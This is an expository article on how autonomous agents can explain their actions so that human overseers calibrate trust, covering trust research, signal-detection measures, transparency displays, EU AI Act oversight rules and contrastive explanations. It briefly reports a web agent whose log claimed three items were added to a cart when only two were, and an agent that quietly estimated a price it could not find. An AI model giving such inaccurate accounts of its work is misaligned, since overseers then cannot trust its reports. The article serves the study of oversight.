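# Explaining what autonomous agents do so that human overseers can trust them to the right degree

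## Why does an overseer need an agent to explain itself?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include search-and-rescue robots, self-driving cars, and language-model programs that browse the web, write code and shop for their users. The overseer is the person responsible for watching the agent, judging its actions and intervening. An explanation is information given to a person about why the agent took an action or plans to take one. Research on such explanations goes back to early expert systems, some of which simply replayed their chains of reasoning for the user, and now spans human-factors psychology, robotics, machine learning and law. Explanations are meant to help the overseer rely on the agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong, without redoing the whole job.

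Overseeing an agent can be hard even when the task is an everyday one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, used a web agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

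A user who knew that the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find the real one could have caught that error without knowing how a language model works. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which two participants noticed, and used one day's ticket price although prices changed from day to day, which three noticed. A user can't see these choices in a single dollar total, and couldn't easily have ruled them out in the instructions, since few people think about resident discounts before they come across one. Noticing was sometimes not enough. One participant saw that the agent had strayed from the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

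### Trust and reliance

That remark combines an attitude and an action, which Lee and See (2004) distinguish in their review, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting the dollar figure. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Researchers therefore can't measure trust by counting how often people accept an agent's actions, or tell from a trust questionnaire what people will do.

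An overseer can err by accepting an agent's action when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the broader terms "misuse" and "disuse" for automation in general. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

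Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose, for example, that a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the healthy hours. In a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to a badly set alarm. Overseers would presumably also learn to disregard an agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval of harmless steps.

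Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is. Lee and See add that trust can also be more or less fine-grained. It has good resolution if it moves a lot when the agent's capability changes a lot. It has high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and particular moments, so that a user trusts the web agent to read a price off a page but not to supply one that is missing. This matters more than it may seem. Take an agent that is right 90 times in 100, and an overseer who believes exactly that. On average, the overseer's trust is perfectly calibrated. But if nothing marks out the ten bad cases, and a wrong acceptance costs about as much as a wrong rejection, the sensible policy is to accept everything, and all ten errors go through. A track record can set the general level of trust. It cannot pick out the guessed ticket price, and that is the main reason for wanting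 an explanation as well. (Researchers have separate measures for an overseer's skill at telling right from wrong and for a mere leaning to accept.)

Case-by-case knowledge could come from the three kinds of information that Lee and See identify behind trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as intended. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. The aquarium users had little information about performance, since none had used Magentic-UI before, and they lacked a piece of information about its process.

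Lee and See warn, though, that making such information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people also form trust by analogy and by feeling. General suspicion is not an obvious remedy either. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

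### Explaining an agent and explaining a classifier

Most work on explainable AI developed around classifiers, which take one input, such as an email, and return one output, such as the label "spam". *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a fixed mapping, y = f(x). The usual explanation is a feature attribution, a score for how much each part of x (each word, say) contributed to y. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing these scores.

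An agent produces a trajectory, which Chaduvula and colleagues write as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at a step, a the action it takes and o what it observes in return. Success or failure belongs to the whole of τ. In the aquarium task the final sum may have been flawless arithmetic on a bad input, and the bad input may have entered many steps earlier, after a search that came back empty. Scoring the words of the user's request by importance would not bring that to light.

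An agent's goals also make its behaviour harder to explain. The natural answer to "why did you use that price?" is that the task called for a total and one term was missing, which describes a plan. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) therefore separates data-driven explanation, which covers how a learned model gets from input to output, from goal-driven explanation, which covers an agent's actions and the reasons for them. The overseer cannot look those reasons up in a manual. *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) notes that older automation performs a pre-programmed set of actions, while an agent can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate.

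An agent also acts on its own mistakes, whereas a classifier's wrong label has no effect until somebody acts on it. The agent may place an order, delete a file or drive a car, and its next step starts from the situation that action created. Some of these actions are irreversible, so Magentic-UI pauses for the user's approval before taking one. An explanation helps the user decide only if it comes before the action and is short enough to read during that pause.

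Chaduvula and colleagues tested both styles of explanation. On an ordinary classification task, attribution methods ranked features consistently (rank correlation 0.86). On two sets of agent tasks, airline customer service and web research, the same methods could show which general behaviours went with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a given failed run. A language-model judge that read the full record of each run, without being told the outcome, did identify specific breakdowns. The most telling was losing track of the state of the task, which was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones and went with a 49% lower probability of success. The contrast comes partly from the methods themselves, because a ranking over many runs cannot identify a step in one of them. The judge's labels are also model output and could be wrong. Chaduvula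 and colleagues allow that attribution could still help explain single steps if it came with a list of the actions open to the agent at the time. The results do seem to show that an explanation has to include the record of the run.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, had set out what such an explanation should cover well before language-model agents existed. Their model case is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little or no human contact, and afterwards sits through a debriefing. They call the general ability to account for its decisions "explainable agency", and they require four things of an agent that has it:

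- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, why it preferred one, and what it expected from each.
- It can report what it actually did, in more or less detail as the listener wishes, and relate those actions to its goals and plans.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and on request what would have been better in hindsight or what it would have done had things gone otherwise.
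- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Langley and colleagues argue that to explain itself, an agent must be able to represent its choices and its criteria for making them, remember what it considered and did, and search that memory to answer questions. They knew of no system in 2017 that met all four of their requirements. The requirement to explain departures from the plan would have helped the aquarium users most, because the missing youth price was such a departure.

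They assume the agent plans by searching through explicit options, so it has a list of rejected alternatives to report. An agent that learned its behaviour from rewards, or one that runs on a language model, may have no such list. They also concentrate on explanations given after the mission. A debriefing can improve the next mission and help settle who was at fault, but it comes too late for an overseer who had to decide whether to let the action happen.

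Their proposal for testing explanations has held up better. They write that ratings of clarity and trust are useful, but that a more objective measure is whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict what it will do in new situations. The test needs a comparison group that watched the agent without hearing its explanations, since people learn a good deal from watching. Prediction is also not quite the skill an overseer needs, because someone can foresee an action without seeing that it is a mistake. Still, a user who could predict that this agent fills gaps with estimates would know where to look for mistakes. Researchers seldom run such tests. Verhagen cites a finding that fewer than 1% of studies in explainable AI examine empirically how well explanations work on people.

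### Transparent, plausible, faithful

Writers in the field use "transparency" and "explainability" loosely, and Verhagen collects definitions under which both mean how understandable a system is. Verhagen then draws a more useful distinction between disclosing information and clarifying it. A transparent agent displays its goals, reasoning and expected results whether or not anyone asks, while an explanation gives the reason for what the agent does. A firefighting robot whose screen always shows its map and next destination is transparent. If it adds that it is heading for the stairwell because the corridor is too hot, it is also explaining itself. An overseer may need both, because even a complete display can leave the robot's reason unclear, and the reason may be of little use to someone who cannot see where the robot is.

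A plausible explanation sounds convincing, but it may not be faithful, that is, it may not report what actually produced the action. Papagni and colleagues treat plausibility as a key quality of explanations for lay users, but they also list the fact that an explanation can be both plausible and untruthful among the main limits of explainability. In the pizza order from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, for example, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

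False reasons are harder to spot than false reports of what happened. Verhagen observes that people who see a robot enter a burning house can make sense of it by assuming that the robot wants to save a victim. Suppose the robot's software actually sends it to the nearest unmapped space. The explanation "I am going in to look for victims" would then be unfaithful but plausible, especially to onlookers who had already assumed it. Both reasons would lead the robot into the house. But if somebody called for help from a room it had already mapped, an overseer who believed the explanation would expect the robot to turn back, and it would drive on. This is a strong argument for the prediction test, provided that the test includes situations where the stated reason and the real one would lead to different actions.

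*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) bases explanations on the record of the agent's run. Its method splits the user's goal into separate requirements and checks, at every step, whether the agent acts as if each one were settled and whether the record contains evidence that it is. It also separates evidence in the agent's own notes from evidence returned by a tool or website. Human and automated raters found the resulting explanations more faithful than those from a language model that was just given the record and asked to explain it. But if the aquarium agent had written its estimate in its notes, the method would probably label the youth price "self-grounded", which counts as consistent behaviour, and the user would have to know that the label means the price has no outside source. Faithfulness here also means that an explanation matches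 the record, not the computation inside the model that chose the action.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes remote biometric identification but would hardly include a ticket-price finder. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article mentions interpretation tools but does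 not require the system to explain itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness duty hard to enforce and criticises the law for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

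## How can one tell whether trust is calibrated?

A company could give its agent an explanation panel and a stop button, tick both off against Article 14, and still not know whether the people using it catch any mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may achieve nothing, while experiments with overseers in many different settings take a lot of resources. Experiments also commonly measure trust with a questionnaire, which is a poor guide to calibration.

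### Trust ratings

Suppose users rate their trust in an agent at 4.5 out of 7, and at 5.5 once it explains itself. The explanations may have helped if users trusted the agent too little before, but they made things worse if users already trusted it too much. We can't tell which happened from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about the agent. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a validation study of such questionnaires, distinguishes perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's assessment, from actual trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Research on explanations has often overlooked this distinction. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observes that the literature frequently gives trust as a main reason for explaining AI but seldom specifies exactly how explanations are connected to it.

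One kind of trustworthiness can increase without the other. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which students chose uninhabited vehicles for missions. A fuller display raised trust ratings but did not make the students better at rejecting wrong advice.

Even if the agent's true reliability is known, a questionnaire can't fully show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody can say what reliability a rating of 5.5 out of 7 corresponds to. A single-item scale also can't separate trust in the agent's reading of a listed price from trust in its guess at a missing one, or show whether a person answers related questions consistently. The vehicle experiment used six items, which helps with consistency, but the students filled them in only once per hundred decisions. Bhatti (2021) points out in *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory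 Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* that trust fluctuates, while questionnaires capture it after the fact or at one moment. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why an overseer accepted an action, since the reason may be trust or just lack of time.

### Acceptance, prediction and joint performance

Acceptance and intervention rates record what people do, but they mean little unless one also knows how often the agent is right. Accepting 95 actions out of 100 is sensible if the agent is almost always right and alarming if it is wrong 25 times. Acceptance rates can also overstate reliance, because an overseer who had already worked out the same answer would agree with the agent anyway. For some datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) accounts for this by comparing people who received advice with a control group that did not. It divides the difference between the two groups' decisions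 by the difference that the advice could have made.

Langley and colleagues proposed testing whether people can predict the agent's next action, which doesn't require anyone to let a real mistake through. For oversight, it is more useful to ask people to predict whether the next action will be a mistake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes calibration as expertise in predicting automation's errors. However, asking for a prediction before every action might make people more watchful.

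Joint performance is the score that overseer and agent achieve together, and a demanding test compares it with the score of whichever does better alone. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that AI help raised people's average results in earlier experiments, but that the pair often did worse than its stronger member would have done alone. If an agent gets 75 cases right by itself and 72 under supervision, supervision makes the results worse, at least if all errors are equally serious. A joint score also doesn't show the mix of errors, so it can rise even when fewer mistakes are caught.

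### Signal detection from scratch

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, such as whether a listener could tell a faint tone from silence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For an overseer, a right action corresponds to the tone and a wrong action to silence.

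The overseer forms an impression of how sound each action is. Right actions look sounder on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The overseer accepts any action that looks sound enough to meet a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion lets through more right actions and more wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to accept more of the right actions and fewer of the wrong ones is to reduce the overlap.

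Two proportions describe the overseer's decisions. The hit rate is the share of right actions that the overseer accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong actions that the overseer accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

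d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the overseer's average impression of a right action and that of a wrong one. When d′ is zero, the overseer can't tell right actions from wrong ones. Response bias, c, is the distance of the overseer's criterion from the neutral midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means the overseer leans toward accepting actions.

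Here is an invented example. An agent acts in 100 cases and is right in 75.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted (of 75) | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong actions accepted (of 25) | 10 | 15 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 75 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.88 |

In the first column, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and c is −½(0.842 − 0.253), or about −0.29. The second column works the same way, with 1.501 and 0.253.

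The explanations increased the number of good decisions and slightly increased sensitivity. Shown one right and one wrong action side by side, an overseer with these values of d′ would pick the right one about 78% of the time without explanations and 81% with them. But the overseer's tendency to accept actions grew much more, and the overseer accepted five more wrong ones. If sensitivity had risen to 1.25 while c stayed at −0.29, the overseer would have accepted about 62 right actions and 9 wrong ones, which is better on both counts than without explanations.

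Such a shift may not show up in accuracy at all. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found no significant difference in overall accuracy on a word puzzle between people with and without AI recommendations, although the recommendations led people to need less evidence before saying yes.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the case of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies that suit it would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see faults. Poor sensitivity calls for better information or better conditions for using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention or training among the reasons why overseers miss a cue. (Anyone comparing studies should check what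 counts as a hit. Peh and colleagues count the errors a person corrects, so a leaning to accept gives a positive c in their formula.)

### Pricing the errors

When an agent can delete files, wrongly accepting an action and wrongly rejecting one aren't equally bad, but counting good decisions treats them as if they were. We can instead count each wrong rejection as 1 unit of harm and score the 100 cases again, adding two overseers who don't look at the actions.

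| Cost of one wrong acceptance | Without explanations | With explanations | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 115 | 155 | 250 | 75 |

With explanations, the overseer makes 5 wrong rejections and 15 wrong acceptances. If a wrong acceptance counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection, the weighted total is 5 + 150 = 155. This is 40 more than without explanations, and with or without them the overseer does worse than someone who never lets the agent act. Explanations lower the total only if a wrong acceptance counts less than twice as much as a wrong rejection. When both errors count equally, the overseer without explanations does no better than the agent alone, but at ten to one that overseer's total is 135 lower than the agent's.

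Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best criterion. Adapted to this case, it tells the overseer to accept when the impression is more likely to come from a right action than from a wrong one by a factor of at least

(share of wrong actions ÷ share of right actions) × (cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ cost of a wrong rejection).

With equal costs the factor is 25/75, or one third. Dividing its natural logarithm by d′ gives the best c, which for a d′ of 1.25 is −0.88. The overseer with explanations already had this criterion, so their strong leaning to accept is not a fault when the costs are equal. If accepting a wrong action costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the factor is 10/3 and the best c is about +0.96. An overseer that strict would accept only 27 or 28 of the right actions and one or two of the wrong ones, at a cost of about 62 units. An overseer without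 explanations could do no better than about 66, so the gain in sensitivity still reduces the cost, provided that the overseer also becomes much more cautious. Peh and colleagues define overreliance along these lines, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

### Resolution and specificity

An instruction or a warning about the consequences of errors can shift an overseer's criterion. Sensitivity is harder to raise because the overseer has to know where the agent tends to fail. Lee and See's other two properties of trust are relevant here.

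An overseer's trust can be correct on average even when its resolution is poor, which Lee and See describe as a wide range of capability mapping onto a narrow range of trust. To continue the invented example, suppose that 70 of the 100 cases involve prices listed on a web page, and the agent gets 68 of them right. In the other 30 the price is missing, and the agent estimates it correctly in only 7. An overseer who puts the agent's reliability at 78% for listed prices and 68% for missing ones has an average of 75%, which matches the agent's overall accuracy. But the overseer's trust is only 10 points lower for missing prices, while the agent's accuracy is about 74 points lower, falling from 97% to 23%.

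An overseer whose trust was specific to each function could accept every listed price and reject every estimate. That overseer would accept 68 right actions and 2 wrong ones, for 91 good decisions, a d′ of about 2.7 and almost no bias. Even with accepting a wrong action weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting a right one, the errors would total only 27 units. The overseer would need to know only that the agent's estimates are usually wrong, and would need a display showing which prices are estimates, but would not need to be good at spotting errors in general.

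Trust that is specific to the moment would also drop when a shop redesigned its pages and the agent started misreading prices. To test whether trust is specific to the function or the moment, a researcher has to know how the agent's capability varies across both, and record trust separately for each. Comparing averages is not enough. In a study of human-agent teams, Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy found that people trusted a more reliable agent more. Trust moved in the right direction, but this finding doesn't show whether it rose by the right amount, or whether people knew which of the agent's actions to doubt.

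### Belief, choice and outcome together

In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) try to measure appropriate trust case by case. In their experiment, 160 people estimated the calories in a pictured dish by choosing one of four options. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and its explanation, ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate better than they could, and chose whose answer to submit. Each round therefore shows whether the participant thought the assistant was better, whose answer they submitted, and whose answer was closer to the correct one.

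Trust is appropriate when a person's belief about whether they or the assistant will be closer, their choice of answer, and the actual result all agree. People over-trust the assistant when they believe in it and choose its answer, but their own was closer. They under-trust it when they believe in themselves and submit their own answer, but the assistant's was closer. The remaining combinations are inconsistencies, in which people choose against their stated belief, with a good or bad outcome. Mehrotra and colleagues compare this to drivers who trust an automatic gearbox but change gear by hand because they enjoy it.

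This improves on a single rating because it measures attitude and action separately and checks both against the facts. Depending on the kind of explanation, trust was appropriate in 41% to 55% of rounds. Over-trust and under-trust together made up less than a quarter, and inconsistencies made up roughly 28% to 40%. Some of the inconsistencies may come from the tick-box, because an empty box is counted as the person believing they are better, but it might mean that they saw no difference or didn't bother to tick it.

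The definition also judges trust by the outcome of a single case, so someone who sensibly follows a good assistant counts as over-trusting if it does badly that time. It also treats relying on the closer answer as appropriate, even when that answer is wrong. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, the correct answer is 97, the person picks 66 and the assistant picks 143. If the person believed in their own answer and submitted it, their trust would count as appropriate, although 66 is wrong and loses points. The measure suits a choice between two workers better than it suits an overseer, who can also reject an action because neither answer is good enough.

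### Error rates and stakes

Laboratory agents make many mistakes. The calorie assistant was right in 11 of 15 rounds, Benk and Miller set theirs to 70% accuracy, and the vehicle adviser was right 75% of the time, partly because the researchers needed enough wrong cases to analyse. An agent that errs in 1% of its actions would produce few such cases. The best criterion for accepting an agent's output depends on how common errors are, so a person's leaning towards accepting or rejecting it when 25% of outputs are wrong is a poor guide to their leaning when 1% are.

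d′ is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. An overseer who rejects every wrong action has a false acceptance rate of 0, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. Rejecting all of 5 wrong actions then gives a rate of 0.083, and rejecting all of 50 gives 0.0098. With equal hit rates, the two values of d′ differ by almost a full unit, though both overseers rejected every wrong action. Even with 25 wrong actions, as in the invented example, a single overseer's wrong acceptances could easily rise from 10 to 15 by chance, since that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

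The formulas also assume that impressions of right and wrong actions both follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal width especially doubtful, and if it fails, d′ changes with response bias. It is worth asking overseers how sure they are, say from 1 to 6, because graded answers can test the assumption and accept-or-reject decisions can't.

Planting errors in otherwise real work would provide more wrong cases. Peh and colleagues do this in a test of how well people check AI drafts. They also include true but surprising statements, so that a person who distrusts everything unusual loses marks too. However, planting errors makes them more common than they would be in ordinary work.

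Real stakes are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, but participants in these experiments had little to lose. A wrong calorie answer lost a participant ten points towards a €15 voucher for the top three scorers, and the students choosing vehicles could earn at most 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Both groups also learned the correct answer after every decision, whereas the overseer of a real agent may learn it weeks later or never.

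## What should an explanation of an agent's action contain?

An explanation can help an overseer tell right actions from wrong ones only if it includes something that differs between them. People make a similar choice when they explain one another's behaviour. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) gives the example of a man pulling out his wallet in front of a cashier. An onlooker sees a person who wants something, believes that he must pay for it and intends to do so, not just a large object handling a small one.

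Malle describes a desire as the end a person works towards, and beliefs as the parts of the path to that end. An intention differs from a desire because it concerns the person's own action and commits them to it. Miller (2017), reviewing Malle's work in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adds valuings to the reasons people give. A woman might take the train because she wants to see her sister (a desire), thinks the road is closed (a belief) and would rather read than drive (a valuing).

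People give reasons of this kind only for what someone does on purpose. Malle counts an action as intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would bring it about, intended to act, had the skill to do it and was aware of doing it. For anything else, people cite plain causes. A robot might knock a cup off a table because its goal was to clear the table or because its gripper was wet. An overseer needs to know which explanation applies, because changing the robot's instructions could change its goal but wouldn't fix a wet gripper.

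Miller also reports research in which people explaining actions put desires ahead of beliefs and left out beliefs that were already clear to the listener. This habit would serve an overseer badly, because the user normally supplies an agent's main goal, so the mistake is more likely to be in what the agent took to be true. "I needed a total for four visits" would have correctly described the aquarium agent's desire but left out that the agent had not found a youth price.

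These words apply most literally to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which keep separate records of the three. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes how such an agent updates its beliefs from its sensors, messages and own inferences, then selects goals and carries out a plan. When a BDI agent reports that it believed a corridor was blocked, it can be reading out an entry in its memory. Planners and learned policies may have no such entry, in which case somebody has to construct the explanation.

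### Fact and foil

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences, and concluded that people want to know why an event happened instead of something else they had expected, and rarely want its complete cause. The event is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of turning on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is a reason to do either.

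A foil makes the explainer's job easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it's enough to point out that the animal has six legs and not eight, even though other animals besides beetles have six legs. A foil also shows which part of the agent's behaviour the person doesn't understand. The foil may be another action, another agent or another time. For example, someone might ask why this drone turned back when that one carried on, or why the car stopped here today but not yesterday.

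People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid. Other people are good at guessing it from tone and context, but a machine may not be. Reading "why did you do that?" as "why did you do that instead of not doing it?" doesn't help, because a proper answer would then have to list every cause. Miller notes that some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a hidden foil. People who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes, but those who ask because something surprised them, as overseers often will, usually have an alternative in mind.

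Miller also suggests that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing one may sometimes be better. This is poor advice for oversight, because a convincing explanation of a wrong action makes the overseer more likely to allow the action.

### What to show before anyone asks

People ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but a wrong action may not look surprising. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model covers what an agent should display without being asked. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set it out for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, drawing on the belief-desire-intention design and on Lee and See's purpose, process and performance.

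Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. The researcher Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives an imagined example in which a soldier's display shows that mortar fire recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge shelters another path. The soldier perceives both facts, understands that enemy troops may be near, projects that the first path is likely to be dangerous, and moves the squad to the sheltered one. SAT applies the same division to the agent, with one level of display for each part.

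**Level 1** covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. In one prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, the map shows a possible route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

**Level 2** covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Chen and colleagues describe a display on which a vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

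**Level 3** covers the outcomes the agent expects and how uncertain they are. Bhaskara describes a display for a supply-carrying robot that uses red blocks to show the resources an action will probably consume. One solid block beside one half-transparent block means that consumption is certain to be at least low and could be moderate. Another interface uses text to explain that the length of a search is uncertain and that the agent assumes the missing man "will be found quickly".

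Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separable. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result (levels 1 and 3), but then can't check the agent's reasons (level 2). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives an example of what level 2 can add. An agent reports that its plan satisfies three constraints, and the operator knows, from information the agent lacks, that one of them doesn't matter. Without the list, the operator may never realise that a better plan exists. The paper also revises the model so that information flows both ways, which would let the operator tell the agent to ignore that constraint.

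Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because trust should fall if a display reveals that the agent is unreliable.

Level 3 conflicts somewhat with Miller's finding that probabilities explain less well than causes do, partly because the two serve different purposes. "There was a 70% chance of fog" doesn't explain well why a convoy changed its route, but it helps someone decide whether to approve the change. Chen and colleagues found that numerical probabilities confuse people, and suggest ranges or graphics instead. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than failure, since people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. But showing an 80% chance of success without the 20% chance of failure might make operators more willing to accept every plan, good or bad.

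SAT sorts information into levels but doesn't cover how much of each to show. Experiments that add the levels one at a time have had mixed results, and the display can easily end up with more information than anyone will read.

### An agent that fetches coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the foil to decide what to leave out. The running example is an office agent that wants coffee and can get it in three ways:

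- The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and getting it requires a staff card.
- A colleague called Ann has a decent machine in her office, but she has to be there.
- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

A goal-plan tree represents these options. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, and the agent must choose one of the three branches below it. Each branch has a condition that must hold, such as having money. In the kitchen branch, the agent gets a staff card, then goes to the kitchen, then gets the coffee. The first step is a choice between the agent's own card and a colleague's.

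Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen, and someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm answers by starting from that action and working through the tree.

The explanation includes desires from the goals above the action. It leaves out any goal that is only a choice between options, because "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".

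The algorithm takes beliefs from three sources. It starts with the conditions that had to be true for the agent to carry out this action and the ones before it, except those that the agent's own earlier steps had brought about. It then adds the conditions that allowed the branches the agent took, and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches.

Valuings compare the option the agent chose with the others that were open to it. If the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, the algorithm records that it preferred the kitchen.

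The resulting answer includes six factors. But if the person asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer includes only two of them.

| Factor | Why the full answer includes it | After naming the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: kitchen coffee | It is the goal the card serves | Dropped |
| Belief: I have my own card | The action requires it | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | It opens the kitchen branch | Dropped |
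| Belief: Ann is not in her office | It closes the office branch | Dropped |
| Valuing: my card over a colleague's | Both were available | Kept |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Both were available | Dropped |

The algorithm finds the lowest point in the tree that is above both the fact and the foil, which here is the choice of card. It keeps that choice and everything between it and the action. It drops everything higher up, since wanting kitchen coffee is equally a reason for borrowing a card. It also drops the requirements of earlier actions because, Winikoff argues, people ask about the first action that surprised them, so they presumably accepted the steps before it.

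How much this shortens the explanation depends on the foil. If someone asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the two paths split at the top of the tree. Winikoff's rules then return all six factors, including Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop. If the person names no foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every valid foil, which in this example again gives six factors.

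Contrastive answers leave out more of the full answer when the tree is larger. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared full and contrastive answers for each action and each valid foil. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stopped growing, however long the full one became.

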